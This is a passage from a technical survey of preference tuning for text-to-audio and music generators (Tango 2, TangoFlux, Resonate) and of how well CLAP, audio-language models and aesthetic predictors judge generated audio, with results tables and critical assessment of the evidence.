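Majumder and colleagues trained TANGO for one pass over the winners with the ordinary diffusion loss, then for four passes over the pairs with diffusion DPO and a β of 2,000. This took about 3.5 hours on two A100 GPUs. They released the tuned model as Tango 2 in April 2024.

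In the listening test, at least four annotators rated each clip from 1 to 5. The test used 50 AudioCaps captions that were not in the training data. The average rating for relevance to the caption rose from 3.77 to 4.07, and the average for overall quality from 3.81 to 3.99.

These averages have no reported margins of error. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of one point across captions, testing on 50 captions would leave the average difference uncertain by about 0.28 either way. The gain of 0.30 in relevance would then be just large enough to be convincing, while the gain of 0.18 in quality could be due to chance.

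The automatic scores were mixed. The CLAP score rose from 0.54 to 0.57, but FAD worsened from 2.51 to 2.69. The inception score, which is higher when a classifier can clearly identify the sound in each clip and the clips cover a wide range of sounds, rose from 7.87 to 9.09.

The CLAP score is weak evidence that Tango 2 is better, because Majumder and colleagues used CLAP both to choose the training pairs and to grade the result. The human ratings are the main evidence, even though they cover only 50 captions.

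Majumder and colleagues argue that the advantage over TANGO grows with the number of sounds in the caption. The CLAP scores support this, but the human ratings don't. For captions with one sound, the average human rating for relevance rose by 0.61, while the CLAP score rose by only 0.01. For captions with several sounds, the relevance rating rose by 0.27 and the CLAP score by 0.03. The published averages imply that only five or six of the 50 captions had a single sound, so the larger gain in relevance could be due to chance.

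Timing also improved modestly. On a separate benchmark, the error rate for the order of sounds fell from 88.2% to 87.0%. Tango 2 was better than TANGO at following instructions about when a sound should start and stop and how often it should occur, but slightly worse at getting the duration right.

Majumder and colleagues trained other versions with some kinds of pairs left out:

| Pairs used for tuning | Number of pairs | CLAP score | Inception score | FAD |
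|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TANGO) | 0 | 0.54 | 7.87 | 2.51 |
| All (Tango 2) | 15,025 | 0.57 | 9.09 | 2.69 |
| Only repeated sampling | 5,729 | 0.54 | 8.06 | 2.64 |
| Only altered captions | 9,296 | 0.56 | 8.58 | 2.47 |
| All except altered content | 10,481 | 0.55 | 8.38 | 2.28 |
| All except altered events or order | 10,273 | 0.56 | 8.63 | 2.46 |

The altered captions seem to matter most, since the CLAP score didn't improve without them. But the version without them also had the fewest training pairs, so the cause could be the amount of data rather than the kind. Every smaller version had a better FAD than the full one, and the version without the altered content had the best. Listeners did not rate these versions, so we don't know whether the model trained on the full dataset sounds best or only scores best on CLAP. The table also doesn't include a model trained only on the winners,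 which would show how much DPO added to the first pass of ordinary training.

### TangoFlux: new pairs every round

A fixed dataset lacks the mistakes that a generator starts making only after tuning. *TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO), which generates new pairs in every round of training.

Each round starts with 20,000 captions drawn at random from the 45,000 in the AudioCaps training set. The current model generates five clips for each, and CLAP ranks them. The highest-scoring clip becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring clip the loser. The model trains on these 20,000 pairs for eight passes, becomes the new reference model and generates the clips for the next round. Over five rounds, it generates 500,000 clips, which would take about 500 hours one at a time on a single A40 graphics processor, at the model's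 published speed of 3.7 seconds per clip.

TangoFlux is a flow-matching model, so it predicts velocity instead of noise. On the path (1 − t)ε + th, the noise equals the current point minus t times the velocity. An error in the predicted velocity therefore produces an error t times as large in the implied noise, and a squared error t² times as large. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two predictions as interchangeable forms of the same model. Hung and colleagues therefore replace the four noise errors in the DPO loss with velocity errors, which changes how much each noise level counts. TangoFlux adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the derivation with bell curves applies only indirectly, through an equivalent diffusion model that does have random steps.

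To stop the model from getting worse on the winners, they add its ordinary flow-matching loss on the winner:

CRPO loss = flow-matching DPO loss + squared velocity error on the winner

This breaks the tie in the earlier example, because a winner's error of 0.5002 now gives a slightly higher loss than an error of 0.4998. NotaGen's developers addressed the same weakness in DPO by adding a penalty for making winners less probable.

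The extra term can be very weak, depending on W. With W at 2,000 and a logit of 0.6, the DPO part pushes the winner's error down about 700 times as hard as the extra term does, and it pushes the loser's error up with the same force. The two terms push equally hard on the winner's error only when the logit reaches about 7.6, by which point the model already separates the pair clearly and the DPO part has little effect. At a weight like this, the extra term would mostly limit the damage late in training.

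Hung and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Errors on winners and losers rose in every round with or without the extra term, but after the third round they rose much faster without it. The version with the extra term reached higher CLAP scores and did about as well on two other metrics.

TangoFlux improved on automatic metrics even though its errors on the winners were rising. Fu and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of damage, and in their image model it did accompany worse output. A rising error on the winners is a reason to listen to the output before training further, but it doesn't prove that the output is worse.

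### Fresh or fixed data?

Hung and colleagues compared CRPO, which creates new pairs each round, with a version that reused the first round's pairs. They measured the CLAP score and how much the sounds a classifier detected in a generated clip differed from those it detected in the real recording for the same caption. When the pairs were reused, the CLAP score peaked in the second round, and by the fifth both metrics were worse than after the first. With new pairs, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round, and the difference from the real recordings tended to shrink throughout.

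They attribute the decline to reward over-optimization. The reference model changes after every round, so the penalty for drifting from it resets to zero. Reusing the same pairs can then push the model further in the same direction each round, whereas fresh pairs reflect what the current model does.

The fresh version also drew new captions each round, so it would have used about 95% of the 45,000 by the end, while the fixed version used only 44%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied captions. Generating new clips for the same captions could have separated the effect of new clips from that of more varied captions.

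Another comparison used three datasets, each to tune a fresh copy of the same model for one round. The model's CLAP score was 0.431 before tuning and rose to 0.437 with BATON's data, 0.448 with Audio-Alpaca and 0.453 with the CRPO pairs. Hung and colleagues conclude that CRPO produces better preference data. But CLAP had selected the pairs in the last two datasets, while people had labelled the first, so grading with CLAP favours the last two. The grading and ranking used different but closely related versions of CLAP. The CRPO pairs also came from the model being tuned, while TANGO had generated the clips in the other datasets. The other metrics differed only slightly, and no listeners compared the three results, so we can't conclude that pairs chosen by CLAP are better training data than human labels.

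### How good is TangoFlux?

Over all five rounds, tuning raised TangoFlux's CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480 and lowered its Fréchet distance from 80.2 to 75.1. This distance uses a different embedding space from the FAD figures for Tango 2. Unlike Tango 2, TangoFlux moved closer to real recordings while its CLAP score rose.

For the listening test, GPT-4o wrote 50 difficult captions with three to six sounds each, and people checked them. One describes coins spilling onto a wooden table, followed by the murmur of a tavern crowd and a creaking door. At least four annotators rated each clip from 0 to 100. Hung and colleagues adjusted for differences in how each annotator used the scale and converted the results to Elo ratings:

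| Model | Elo rating, relevance | Elo rating, quality |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 1,628 | 1,501 |
| Tango 2 | 1,507 | 1,419 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1,268 | 1,444 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 1,196 | 1,236 |

Based on the ratings, TangoFlux would beat Tango 2 in about 67% of comparisons on relevance and 62% on quality. Its lead over Stable Audio Open is large on relevance but smaller on quality, where it would win about 58% of comparisons.

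The test doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed, because the annotators never heard the untuned version of TangoFlux. TangoFlux also had a newer architecture than Tango 2 and different training data. On automatic metrics, even the untuned version had a much better Fréchet distance than Tango 2, though a slightly worse CLAP score.

Hung and colleagues call TangoFlux state of the art based on a comparison with three open models available in 2024. That comparison doesn't show how TangoFlux would do against commercial systems or later generators such as StepAudio 3 Gen. A current ranking would need a new listening test with the same captions for every system.

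## Can a machine judge whether a sound matches its text?

A machine can judge fairly well whether a clip contains the sounds named in its prompt. It is much less reliable at judging whether the sounds are in the right order, whether each has the right attributes, and whether the clip leaves out sounds the prompt excludes. Tango 2 and TangoFlux used CLAP to judge the match. Some developers now use an audio-language model instead, which is a language model that can take in audio and answer questions about it.

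### How CLAP puts text and audio in one space

CLAP stands for contrastive language-audio pretraining. One network turns a caption into a vector, and another turns a clip into a vector of the same length. Both learn from batches of matching clips and captions. For each clip, the loss is

−log(exp(s_match / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ))

s_j is the cosine similarity between the clip and caption j, s_match is the clip's similarity to its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned constant. A second term compares each caption with all the clips in the same way. Suppose a batch has three captions, the clip's similarity is 0.5 to its own caption and 0.3 and 0.1 to the others, and τ is 0.1. The right caption gets a probability of 148 / (148 + 20 + 3), or 87%, and the loss is 0.14. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of the others. MuLan, which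 supplied one of MusicRL's rewards, applies the same idea to music.

The cosine became the default reward because it works with any prompt and requires neither human ratings nor a reference recording. The alternatives also looked worse in 2024, when Hung and colleagues wrote that audio-language models gave feedback too noisy to build preference pairs from.

The training task probably also explains CLAP's main weakness, which is its handling of the order of sounds. The networks can usually pick the right caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones by representing only which sounds are in the clip. A batch rarely includes a caption that describes the same sounds in reverse order, so training does little to make the networks represent order.

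### What CLAP gets right and wrong

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, tested eight embedding models, seven of them versions of CLAP, with multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds. When the right option described sounds in the clip, the models chose it 67% to 85% of the time on clips from AudioCaps, compared with 25% for guessing. When the right option described a sound as absent, they chose it at most 1.1% of the time.

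Accuracy so far below chance means that the models consistently prefer a wrong option. For a clip of a barking dog with no speech, "There is no human speech" is true and "there is no dog barking" is false, but the false option tends to get the higher cosine similarity because it mentions the sound in the clip. In five versions of CLAP, changing "with" to "with no" moved the caption's vector only 30% as far as replacing one sound with another. Kuan and Lee also mixed pairs of clips that differed in one sound. On average, a caption that ruled out that sound still matched the clip containing it better than the clip without it. If used as a reward, CLAP would therefore tend to favour clips with the sound the user asked to leave out.

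Subtracting a fraction of the unwanted sound's vector from the caption's vector raised the accuracy of the CLAP models by at most 3.5 points. *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026) describes training a music version of CLAP from scratch with negated captions.

*CompA* (2023) is a test of order and attributes. Its captions use the same words for different sounds, such as a laughing woman with a crying baby and a laughing baby with a crying woman. The strictest score requires a model to match each clip to the right caption and each caption to the right clip. The table combines the human and random baselines from *CompA* with results from Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*:

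| | Order | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4% | 79.8% |
| Random scores | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Five standard versions of CLAP | 1.8–4.5% | 4.1–11.2% |
| A version of CLAP trained for such captions | 33.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, an audio-language model | 45.8% | 24.9% |

Standard CLAP does worse than random scores would. If two captions have nearly the same vector, the one slightly closer to the first clip is usually closer to the second clip too, so CLAP picks the same caption for both. Neither benchmark tests counting, so it is unclear whether CLAP can distinguish two knocks on a door from five.

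Detailed music captions are also difficult. In *MQAScore*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one concept in a caption with a contradictory one and measured how often a randomly chosen true caption scored higher than a randomly chosen altered one, which would be 50% by chance. For CLAP, it was 54% when they changed the mood, 63% for the vocals and 56% for the music's intended use. For MuQ-MuLan, an open model of the same type, it was only 50% to 53%.

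Both models did better with one concept at a time. CLAP scored 67% on mood this way, and 91% on genre and 87% on instruments in separate collections of tagged recordings. So part of the problem is that changing one word in a long caption has little effect on its vector.

### How closely do CLAP scores follow human ratings?

*RELATE* (2025) introduced human ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well clips match their captions. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with CLAP scores for 2,405 clip-caption pairs. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.28.

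Kuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 on the same collection using five versions of CLAP. Takano and colleagues' result may differ partly because they included real recordings. Their correlation on generated clips alone was 0.34.

The correlation also depended on the generator. It was 0.33 for AudioLDM 2, 0.18 for TANGO and 0.14 for Tango 2, which is TANGO after tuning on pairs filtered with CLAP. Tuning on a score may remove the differences in relevance that the score can detect, so that the remaining score differences between clips are mostly errors. But the correlation was already low for TANGO and fell only slightly after tuning.

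Takano and colleagues then fine-tuned CLAP on 1,925 pairs with ratings rescaled to 0–1. Their loss penalized the gap between the cosine similarity and the rating, and added the usual contrastive loss with each pair weighted by its rating. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.46, and from 0.34 to 0.58 on generated clips. This is a large gain from little data, but it may not carry over to new generators, because the test clips came from the same generators as the training clips.

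Better captions are another option. *SonicCaps* (2026) proposes training CLAP on captions that describe the audio more faithfully.

### Turning an answer into a number

An audio-language model could simply write down a rating, but reading its probabilities works better. For AQAScore, Kuan and colleagues ask the model whether the audio contains the sound events described by the prompt, and compute

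score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities of the next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.36 and "no" has 0.09, the score is 0.8. A written "yes" would be the same whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95, so it would be useless for ranking two clips that both roughly match.

With Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, this method's correlation with the RELATE ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.40 when the same model wrote a rating and 0.43 for the best version of CLAP. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model from 2025, reached 0.39 with written ratings. Its probabilities weren't available, so we can't tell how well it would judge with this method.

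The advantage over CLAP is smaller when the task is to choose the better of two clips, as preference tuning requires. On pairs from RELATE with clearly different ratings, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 77.6% of the time and the best version of CLAP 76.0%. On the BATON labels, the figures were 71% and 69% for captions with two sounds, and 68% and 62% for those with three.

Lee and colleagues use a checklist to get a more detailed judgment. They extract the concepts from a music caption with a language model, ask the yes-or-no question about each one, and average the answers separately for genre, instruments, mood, vocals and intended use. The *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) introduced a similar Concept Coverage Score to help screen entries.

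Suppose a prompt asks for sad jazz with a saxophone and a female singer, and the scores are 0.85 for sad, 0.9 for jazz, 0.95 for the saxophone and 0.1 for the singer. A developer can see from these scores that the singer is missing. But training usually needs a single reward, and the average, 0.7, doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing.

Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, agreed with musically trained annotators on 80% to 93% of pairs, depending on the type of concept. CLAP agreed on 55% to 80%, even though it also scored one concept at a time. Judging from the percentages, each type appears to have had only 40 to 60 pairs. The clips were existing recordings, not generated music.

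Lee and colleagues left out key, chords and tempo because audio-language models have trouble detecting them. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) nevertheless uses three such models as raters in experiments where some prompts specify a tempo or key. It uses open models because tuning requires scoring tens of thousands of clips, which would be too expensive with a commercial service.

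### Flow-GRPO

A judge's score can also drive online reinforcement learning, in which the generator keeps producing new clips and learning from their scores throughout training. GRPO needs the probability of each step the generator takes, but a flow-matching model has no such probabilities. Once it has drawn the initial noise, every step is fixed:

x_next = x + v · Δ

Here x is the current latent, v is the predicted velocity and Δ is the step size. Flow-GRPO, which came from image generation, replaces this with a random step. In the notation of the earlier sections, where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (music), it is

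x_next = x + (v − (a² / 2t) · ε̂) · Δ + a · √((1 − t) / t) · √Δ · z

The term ε̂ = x − t · v is the model's estimate of the noise still in x, z is fresh noise, and a sets how random the path is. Each step removes slightly more of the old noise than before and adds new noise to make up for it.

For small steps, this keeps the distribution of latents at each t the same as in the old sampler. For example, suppose every real latent is 0. Halfway through generation, the latents have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a step size of 0.04, the deterministic step reduces it to 0.46. With a = 0.7, the random step first reduces it to 0.44, and the fresh noise then brings it back to 0.46.

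The next latent now comes from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training then works like ordinary GRPO, with each step getting the advantage of the finished clip it led to. Training moves the centre of each bell curve towards the point the sampler reached if the advantage is positive, and away from it if the advantage is negative.

### Resonate

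Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonate*, used this method on a flow-matching generator of everyday sounds with 470 million parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 hours of captioned audio. They then ran Flow-GRPO for 1,000 steps with groups of 24 clips, and used the AQAScore from Qwen2.5-Omni as the reward. For evaluation, they used 1,500 prompts with several sounds each and took the AQAScore from Qwen3-Omni instead. They also reported a CLAP score and production quality according to an aesthetic predictor, a model trained on human ratings:

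| Version | AQAScore | CLAP score | Predicted production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 0.676 | 0.462 | 5.92 |
| Flow-GRPO, CLAP reward | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.06 |
| Flow-GRPO, AQAScore reward | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.06 |

Flow-GRPO clearly beat DPO here. But Li and colleagues report DPO at only one setting, so a better-tuned version might have come closer.

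It is less clear that the audio-language model was a better reward than CLAP. Each reward did best on its own type of score. Predicted production quality was the same for both, and the audio's predicted usefulness was only slightly higher with the AQAScore reward (5.33 against 5.28). No listeners compared the two versions.

Ten audio experts compared Resonate before and after tuning, a comparison the TangoFlux test lacked. Resonate's average rating rose from 3.37 to 3.83 out of 5 for relevance and from 3.44 to 3.86 for overall quality. TangoFlux scored 3.66 for relevance and 3.51 for quality. If each expert rated ten clips per system, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.24. The gains from tuning exceed this, but Resonate's lead over TangoFlux on relevance doesn't. The true margins are wider, because ten clips are a small sample of a generator's output.

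Resonate's claim to be the best system also depends on which other systems the experts heard. The listening test did not include MeanAudio, a generator of similar size whose AQAScore of 0.729 was barely below Resonate's.

### Which reward should GRPO use?

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, compared several rewards on TangoFlux. They first fine-tuned it on an internal collection with longer captions written by language models, and then applied GRPO. One reward was the CLAP score and another was based on Fréchet distance. A third compared the sounds that a classifier detected in the generated clip with those in a real recording, using a KL divergence. (This is separate from the KL penalty.)

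| Reward | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Classifier divergence (lower is better) | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (longer captions only) | 161.9 | 1.028 | 0.546 |
| CLAP | 171.8 | 1.060 | 0.565 |
| Fréchet distance | 157.7 | 1.090 | 0.553 |
| Classifier divergence | 167.5 | 1.021 | 0.559 |
| All three, weighted | 158.8 | 1.012 | 0.567 |

Each reward improved its own metric, but the CLAP reward made both of the other metrics worse. The weighted combination improved all three, although many of the differences are smaller than the published margins of error. Fréchet distance is an odd reward for GRPO, because GRPO needs a score for each clip and Fréchet distance measures whole sets. Gu and colleagues don't explain how they got a score for each clip from it.

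Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning with the longer captions raised the CLAP score from 0.326 to 0.546, and GRPO with the combined reward added only 0.02. Fine-tuning also accounted for 86% of the total improvement in Fréchet distance and 99% of the improvement in classifier divergence. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from the internal recordings rather than the longer captions. There was no listening test, so we don't know whether GRPO made an audible difference.

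The last tuning stage of the challenge entry described in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* used pairs ranked by CLAP, but the CLAP score only went from 0.283 to 0.285, which is within the noise.

### Can we trust an audio-language model as a judge?

A judge model may base its answer on the prompt and largely ignore the audio. Some prompts are easier for generators than others, so it could agree with human ratings to some extent without using the audio. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this with five open models on 2,748 expert-rated clips of generated music.

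When they removed the audio, the correlation with the experts' ratings of text adherence fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, below the 0.19 that the prompt alone could achieve. They also swapped in another generator's clip for the same prompt, and all five judges' scores then followed the expert rating of the new clip. The judges therefore do use the audio when they rate text adherence. (This is less true of musical quality, which the next section covers.)

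Not all the judges use the prompt well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired clips with the wrong prompt, Qwen3-Omni's rating fell by 1.57 points on a 5-point scale, but the four smaller judges' ratings fell by at most 0.46. Among clips from the same generator, Qwen3-Omni's correlation with the experts was 0.34, about the same as one expert's correlation with the others (0.33). The smaller judges' correlations were 0.17 to 0.23. Agreement looked much stronger on single concepts in Lee and colleagues' test, probably because choosing between two opposite descriptions of a recording is easier than rating how fully a generated clip meets a whole prompt.

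The wording of the question seems to matter little when judging text adherence. Qwen3-Omni's correlation stayed between 0.34 and 0.35 across three wordings, and Kuan and colleagues also found little variation between question templates for everyday sounds. CLAP is worse at distinguishing changes in meaning from changes in wording. When Lee and colleagues replaced a mood word with a contradictory one, Qwen3-Omni's score moved 7.4 times as much as when they used a near-synonym, compared with only 1.9 times for CLAP.

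The format of the question matters more. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked judges to write down the probability of a match and then give a rating, three of the four smaller judges mostly repeated their earlier answer. This is a good reason to ask a single question in a fresh conversation and read the probability of "yes", as Li and colleagues did.

The most serious objection is that the judge used for the reward and the judge used for evaluation may miss the same mistakes. Resonate could then make those mistakes more often without any drop in its AQAScore. Li and colleagues used different models for the two roles to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but both are Qwen models and were given the same question. The reward model is also the one that scored 45.8% on order and 24.9% on attributes in the CompA test.

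Some evidence suggests that the gains are not just shared errors. Tuning on either AQAScore or CLAP also raised the other score, and the experts preferred the tuned generator. But CLAP is even worse than AQAScore at judging the order and attributes of sounds, and the experts rated only overall relevance. To find out whether tuning fixed these mistakes, listeners would have to check order and attributes separately in each clip.

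## Can a machine predict how good music sounds to people?

A machine can predict to some extent which of two clips a listener will prefer. On 1,340 votes from Music Arena, the best open predictors chose the same clip as the voter about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy is lower on clips from unfamiliar generators and can fall almost to chance.

Developers build these aesthetic predictors in two main ways. One is regression, in which they collect ratings and train a network to predict the rating a listener would give. The other is to collect listeners' choices between clips and train a network to score the chosen clip higher than the rejected one.

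### Predicting a rating

Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, argue that a single rating of overall quality is too vague, because one listener may base it on the recording and another on how much they like the content. They therefore asked raters for four scores from 1 to 10:

- Production quality: how clear, balanced and well recorded the audio is.
- Production complexity: how many components it contains.
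- Content enjoyment: its emotional impact, its artistic skill and the listener's own experience of it.
- Content usefulness: how likely someone would be to use it as material for something else.

Tjandra and colleagues collected three ratings for each of about 97,000 clips, divided evenly between speech, music and other sounds. An outside company supplied the raters, and 158 qualified by scoring a test set and reaching a correlation above 0.7 with experts on production quality and complexity. Raters were not tested on enjoyment, since it has no right answer. Tjandra and colleagues describe the raters as representing the diverse opinions of the general public, but *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), a report on a competition that used some of the ratings, says they have audio-related backgrounds. Either way, people who agree with experts about production are probably not typical listeners.

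The predictor processes ten seconds of audio at a time. One network turns the excerpt into a vector, and smaller networks turn the vector into the four scores. If y is the human rating and ŷ the prediction, the loss for each score is

(y − ŷ)² + |y − ŷ|

with the ratings rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An error of half a standard deviation costs 0.75, and an error of two standard deviations costs 6. For a longer clip, the program averages the scores of consecutive ten-second pieces.

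It also discards frequencies above 8 kHz and converts the audio to mono, so the predictor can't detect a badly placed instrument in a stereo mix, even though the definition of production quality includes spatial placement.

Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 500 music clips from PAM, a collection with human ratings of overall quality. They also had people rate the clips for enjoyment, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with overall quality. The predicted enjoyment scores had a correlation of only 0.53. A simpler method, also called PAM, reached 0.58 by prompting a version of CLAP about audio quality, with no training on ratings. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that their predictor was at a disadvantage because it had been trained only on real audio, while 400 of the 500 clips were generated.

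*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for judging whole songs, which last three and a half minutes on average. The 16 raters all had formal musical training, and four of them rated each song from 1 to 5 on five criteria: coherence between sections, memorability, natural breathing and phrasing in the vocals, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. The ratings are meant to approximate a consensus of expert musicians, not personal taste. A predictor trained on them estimates what trained musicians would approve of, and the public may not agree.

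The best predictor they trained had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the human ratings on each of the five points. This was a fairly easy test because the test songs came from the same generators as the training songs, and the collection deliberately includes some off-pitch or incomplete songs, which any reasonable predictor should mark down.

The five scores also probably don't measure five different things. When Kim and colleagues used each score to predict listeners' choices in AIME, the accuracies were all between 64% and 65%. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that addresses both problems. One of its test sets adds six generators absent from the training data, and another includes songs that fail in only one respect, such as a song that is memorable but incoherent.

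### Learning from pairs

Training on pairs of clips avoids the problem of raters using the scale differently, but the resulting score only measures how clips compare with each other, not whether any of them is good.

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, CMI-RM, mostly on pairs. It accepts a text description, lyrics and a reference recording, which is everything a user might give a modern song generator. Frozen MuQ-MuLan networks turn these inputs and the generated clip into embeddings. A small transformer combines the parts of the prompt, and another relates the result to the clip. The model outputs one score for musicality and one for how well the clip follows the prompt.

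Most of the training labels came from Qwen3-Omni, the audio-language model from the previous section. Ma and colleagues had it compare about 130,000 pairs of clips twice, once in each order. The order affected its answers, since the same set of clips won 52% of the musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. Ma and colleagues kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which it gave the same answer both times.

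Training on these labels with a target probability of 100% for the winner made CMI-RM overconfident. Its average loss on human choices rose above 1.2, while a model that always answers 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The researchers therefore lowered the target to 90%, and afterwards trained the model on 6,647 human-labelled examples.

Some of those examples were ratings from MusicEval, so CMI-RM is actually a mixture of the two approaches. Ma and colleagues converted the model's score s to the rating scale with

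predicted rating = 3 + 2 · tanh(as + b)

where a and b are adjustable constants. The result always lies between 1 and 5, and the model learns to bring it close to the human rating.

Adding human labels to the machine labels raised accuracy on musicality from 70.8% to 78.2%. The value of the machine labels is less certain. In a separate comparison without MusicEval, CMI-RM reached 75.0% with human labels only and 77.8% when it was trained on the machine labels first. The test had only 500 pairs, so this 2.8-point gain could be due to chance.

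Kim and colleagues built TuneJury, released in June 2026, to test whether a smaller model could do as well without machine labels. It combines three frozen embeddings, two of the audio (from CLAP and MERT) and one of the prompt (from CLAP). A small network turns their combined 2,048 numbers into a single score. Only this network, with 2.8 million parameters, needs training, and a full run takes minutes.

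The 17,554 training pairs all came from human judgments. AIME supplied 71% of them, SongEval 14%, MusicPrefs 11% and Music Arena 3%. SongEval has ratings instead of choices, so Kim and colleagues made pairs from songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

On 2,035 pairs held back from training, TuneJury was right 70.9% of the time. It was right on 91% of the SongEval pairs, which are easy because the filter had removed the close ones, and on 68% of the other pairs.

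TuneJury was more reliable when its scores for two clips were further apart. When the difference was below 0.13, it was right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It was right 77% of the time when the difference was between 0.95 and 1.22, and 97% when it was above 2.64. A developer who wants reliable training pairs could therefore discard those with a small difference. MERT seems to add little, since a version that used only the CLAP embedding of the audio did as well as the full version trained under the same conditions.

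### General models as judges

Ma and colleagues also built a benchmark, CMI-RewardBench, to compare these predictors with general audio-language models. It contains 500 clips from PAM rated for musicality and text adherence, 413 clips from MusicEval rated for musicality, 1,340 pairs from Music Arena, and 500 pairs from their own collection, CMI-Pref.

For CMI-Pref, 31 people described as experts compared 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. They chose the better clip for musicality and, separately, for how well it followed the prompt, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason. When annotators labelled the 500 test pairs again, they agreed with the original choice in 75% of cases on both questions.

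The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice. For CMI-Pref, this is the choice on musicality:

| Model | CMI-Pref, instrumental | CMI-Pref, vocal | CMI-Pref, all | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 61% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| CMI-RM | 76% | 81% | 78% | 73% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that general models are weaker at fine-grained judgments of music. But the Gemini models are weaker mostly on vocal music. On instrumental clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as CMI-RM. Similarly, in Music Arena, Gemini 3 Pro matched 76% of votes on instrumental music and 62% on vocal music. CMI-RM also had an advantage on CMI-Pref because it had trained on other choices from the same project.

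A judge with moderate accuracy may not be responding to the music. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that audio-language judges relied less on the audio when rating musical quality than when rating text adherence. A judge can also score low for reasons unrelated to music. Qwen2-Audio scored 9% on CMI-Pref, far below chance, because it often failed to answer in the required format.

The benchmark's published results include no general model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, so we can't use them to judge the models available in late 2026. Newer models may not be better, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on CMI-Pref.

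### Which predictor is best?

Kim and colleagues compared TuneJury with five other predictors on the same benchmark. One was MuQ-Eval, a regression model trained on the ratings in MusicEval. The first two columns give the rank correlation with human ratings of musicality, and the last two give the share of human choices that each predictor matched. An asterisk marks a result on a collection that also supplied training data for that predictor:

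| Predictor | Trained on | PAM clips | MusicEval | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM method | no ratings | 0.61 | 0.67 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | ratings | 0.54 | 0.62 | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| SongEval | ratings | 0.70 | 0.69 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| MuQ-Eval | ratings | 0.50 | 0.81* | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| CMI-RM | pairs and ratings | 0.66 | 0.83* | 78.2%* | 73.4% |
| TuneJury | pairs | 0.61 | 0.67 | 71.4% | 71.9% |

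The top three predictors are practically tied on Music Arena. SongEval leads TuneJury by only 2.0 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.4 points if the two chose differently on 20% of the 1,340 pairs.

SongEval's predictor does surprisingly well, considering that it learned from ratings of about 2,400 songs, doesn't use the prompt, and wasn't trained on Music Arena users' judgments. Pairs therefore have no obvious advantage over ratings as training data. The comparison isn't clean, though, because SongEval and TuneJury also use different embeddings. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLAP and MERT with MuQ-MuLan and kept the training pairs the same, accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of predictor with the same embeddings on judgments of the same songs.

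MuQ-Eval shows why tests on unfamiliar collections matter. Its correlation was 0.81 on the collection it was trained for but only 0.50 on the PAM clips.

MusicRL's user-preference model was right 60% of the time, much less often than any of these predictors, but its pairs may have been harder. They came from a single generator, whereas Music Arena and AIME compare different generators. A predictor can get many of those cross-generator pairs right by identifying which generator made each clip and picking the clip from the one people usually prefer.

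TuneJury's results fit this explanation. Its average scores ranked the 13 sources in AIME almost exactly as listeners did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, even though it was right on only 67% of individual pairs. On a collection of singing clips outside its training data, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.44 for whole systems and 0.19 for single clips. Averaging many clips cancels random errors, so some improvement at the system level is expected. But preference tuning usually requires choosing between clips from the same generator, and these tests are weak evidence of how well a predictor does that.

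### Have the predictors reached the human ceiling?

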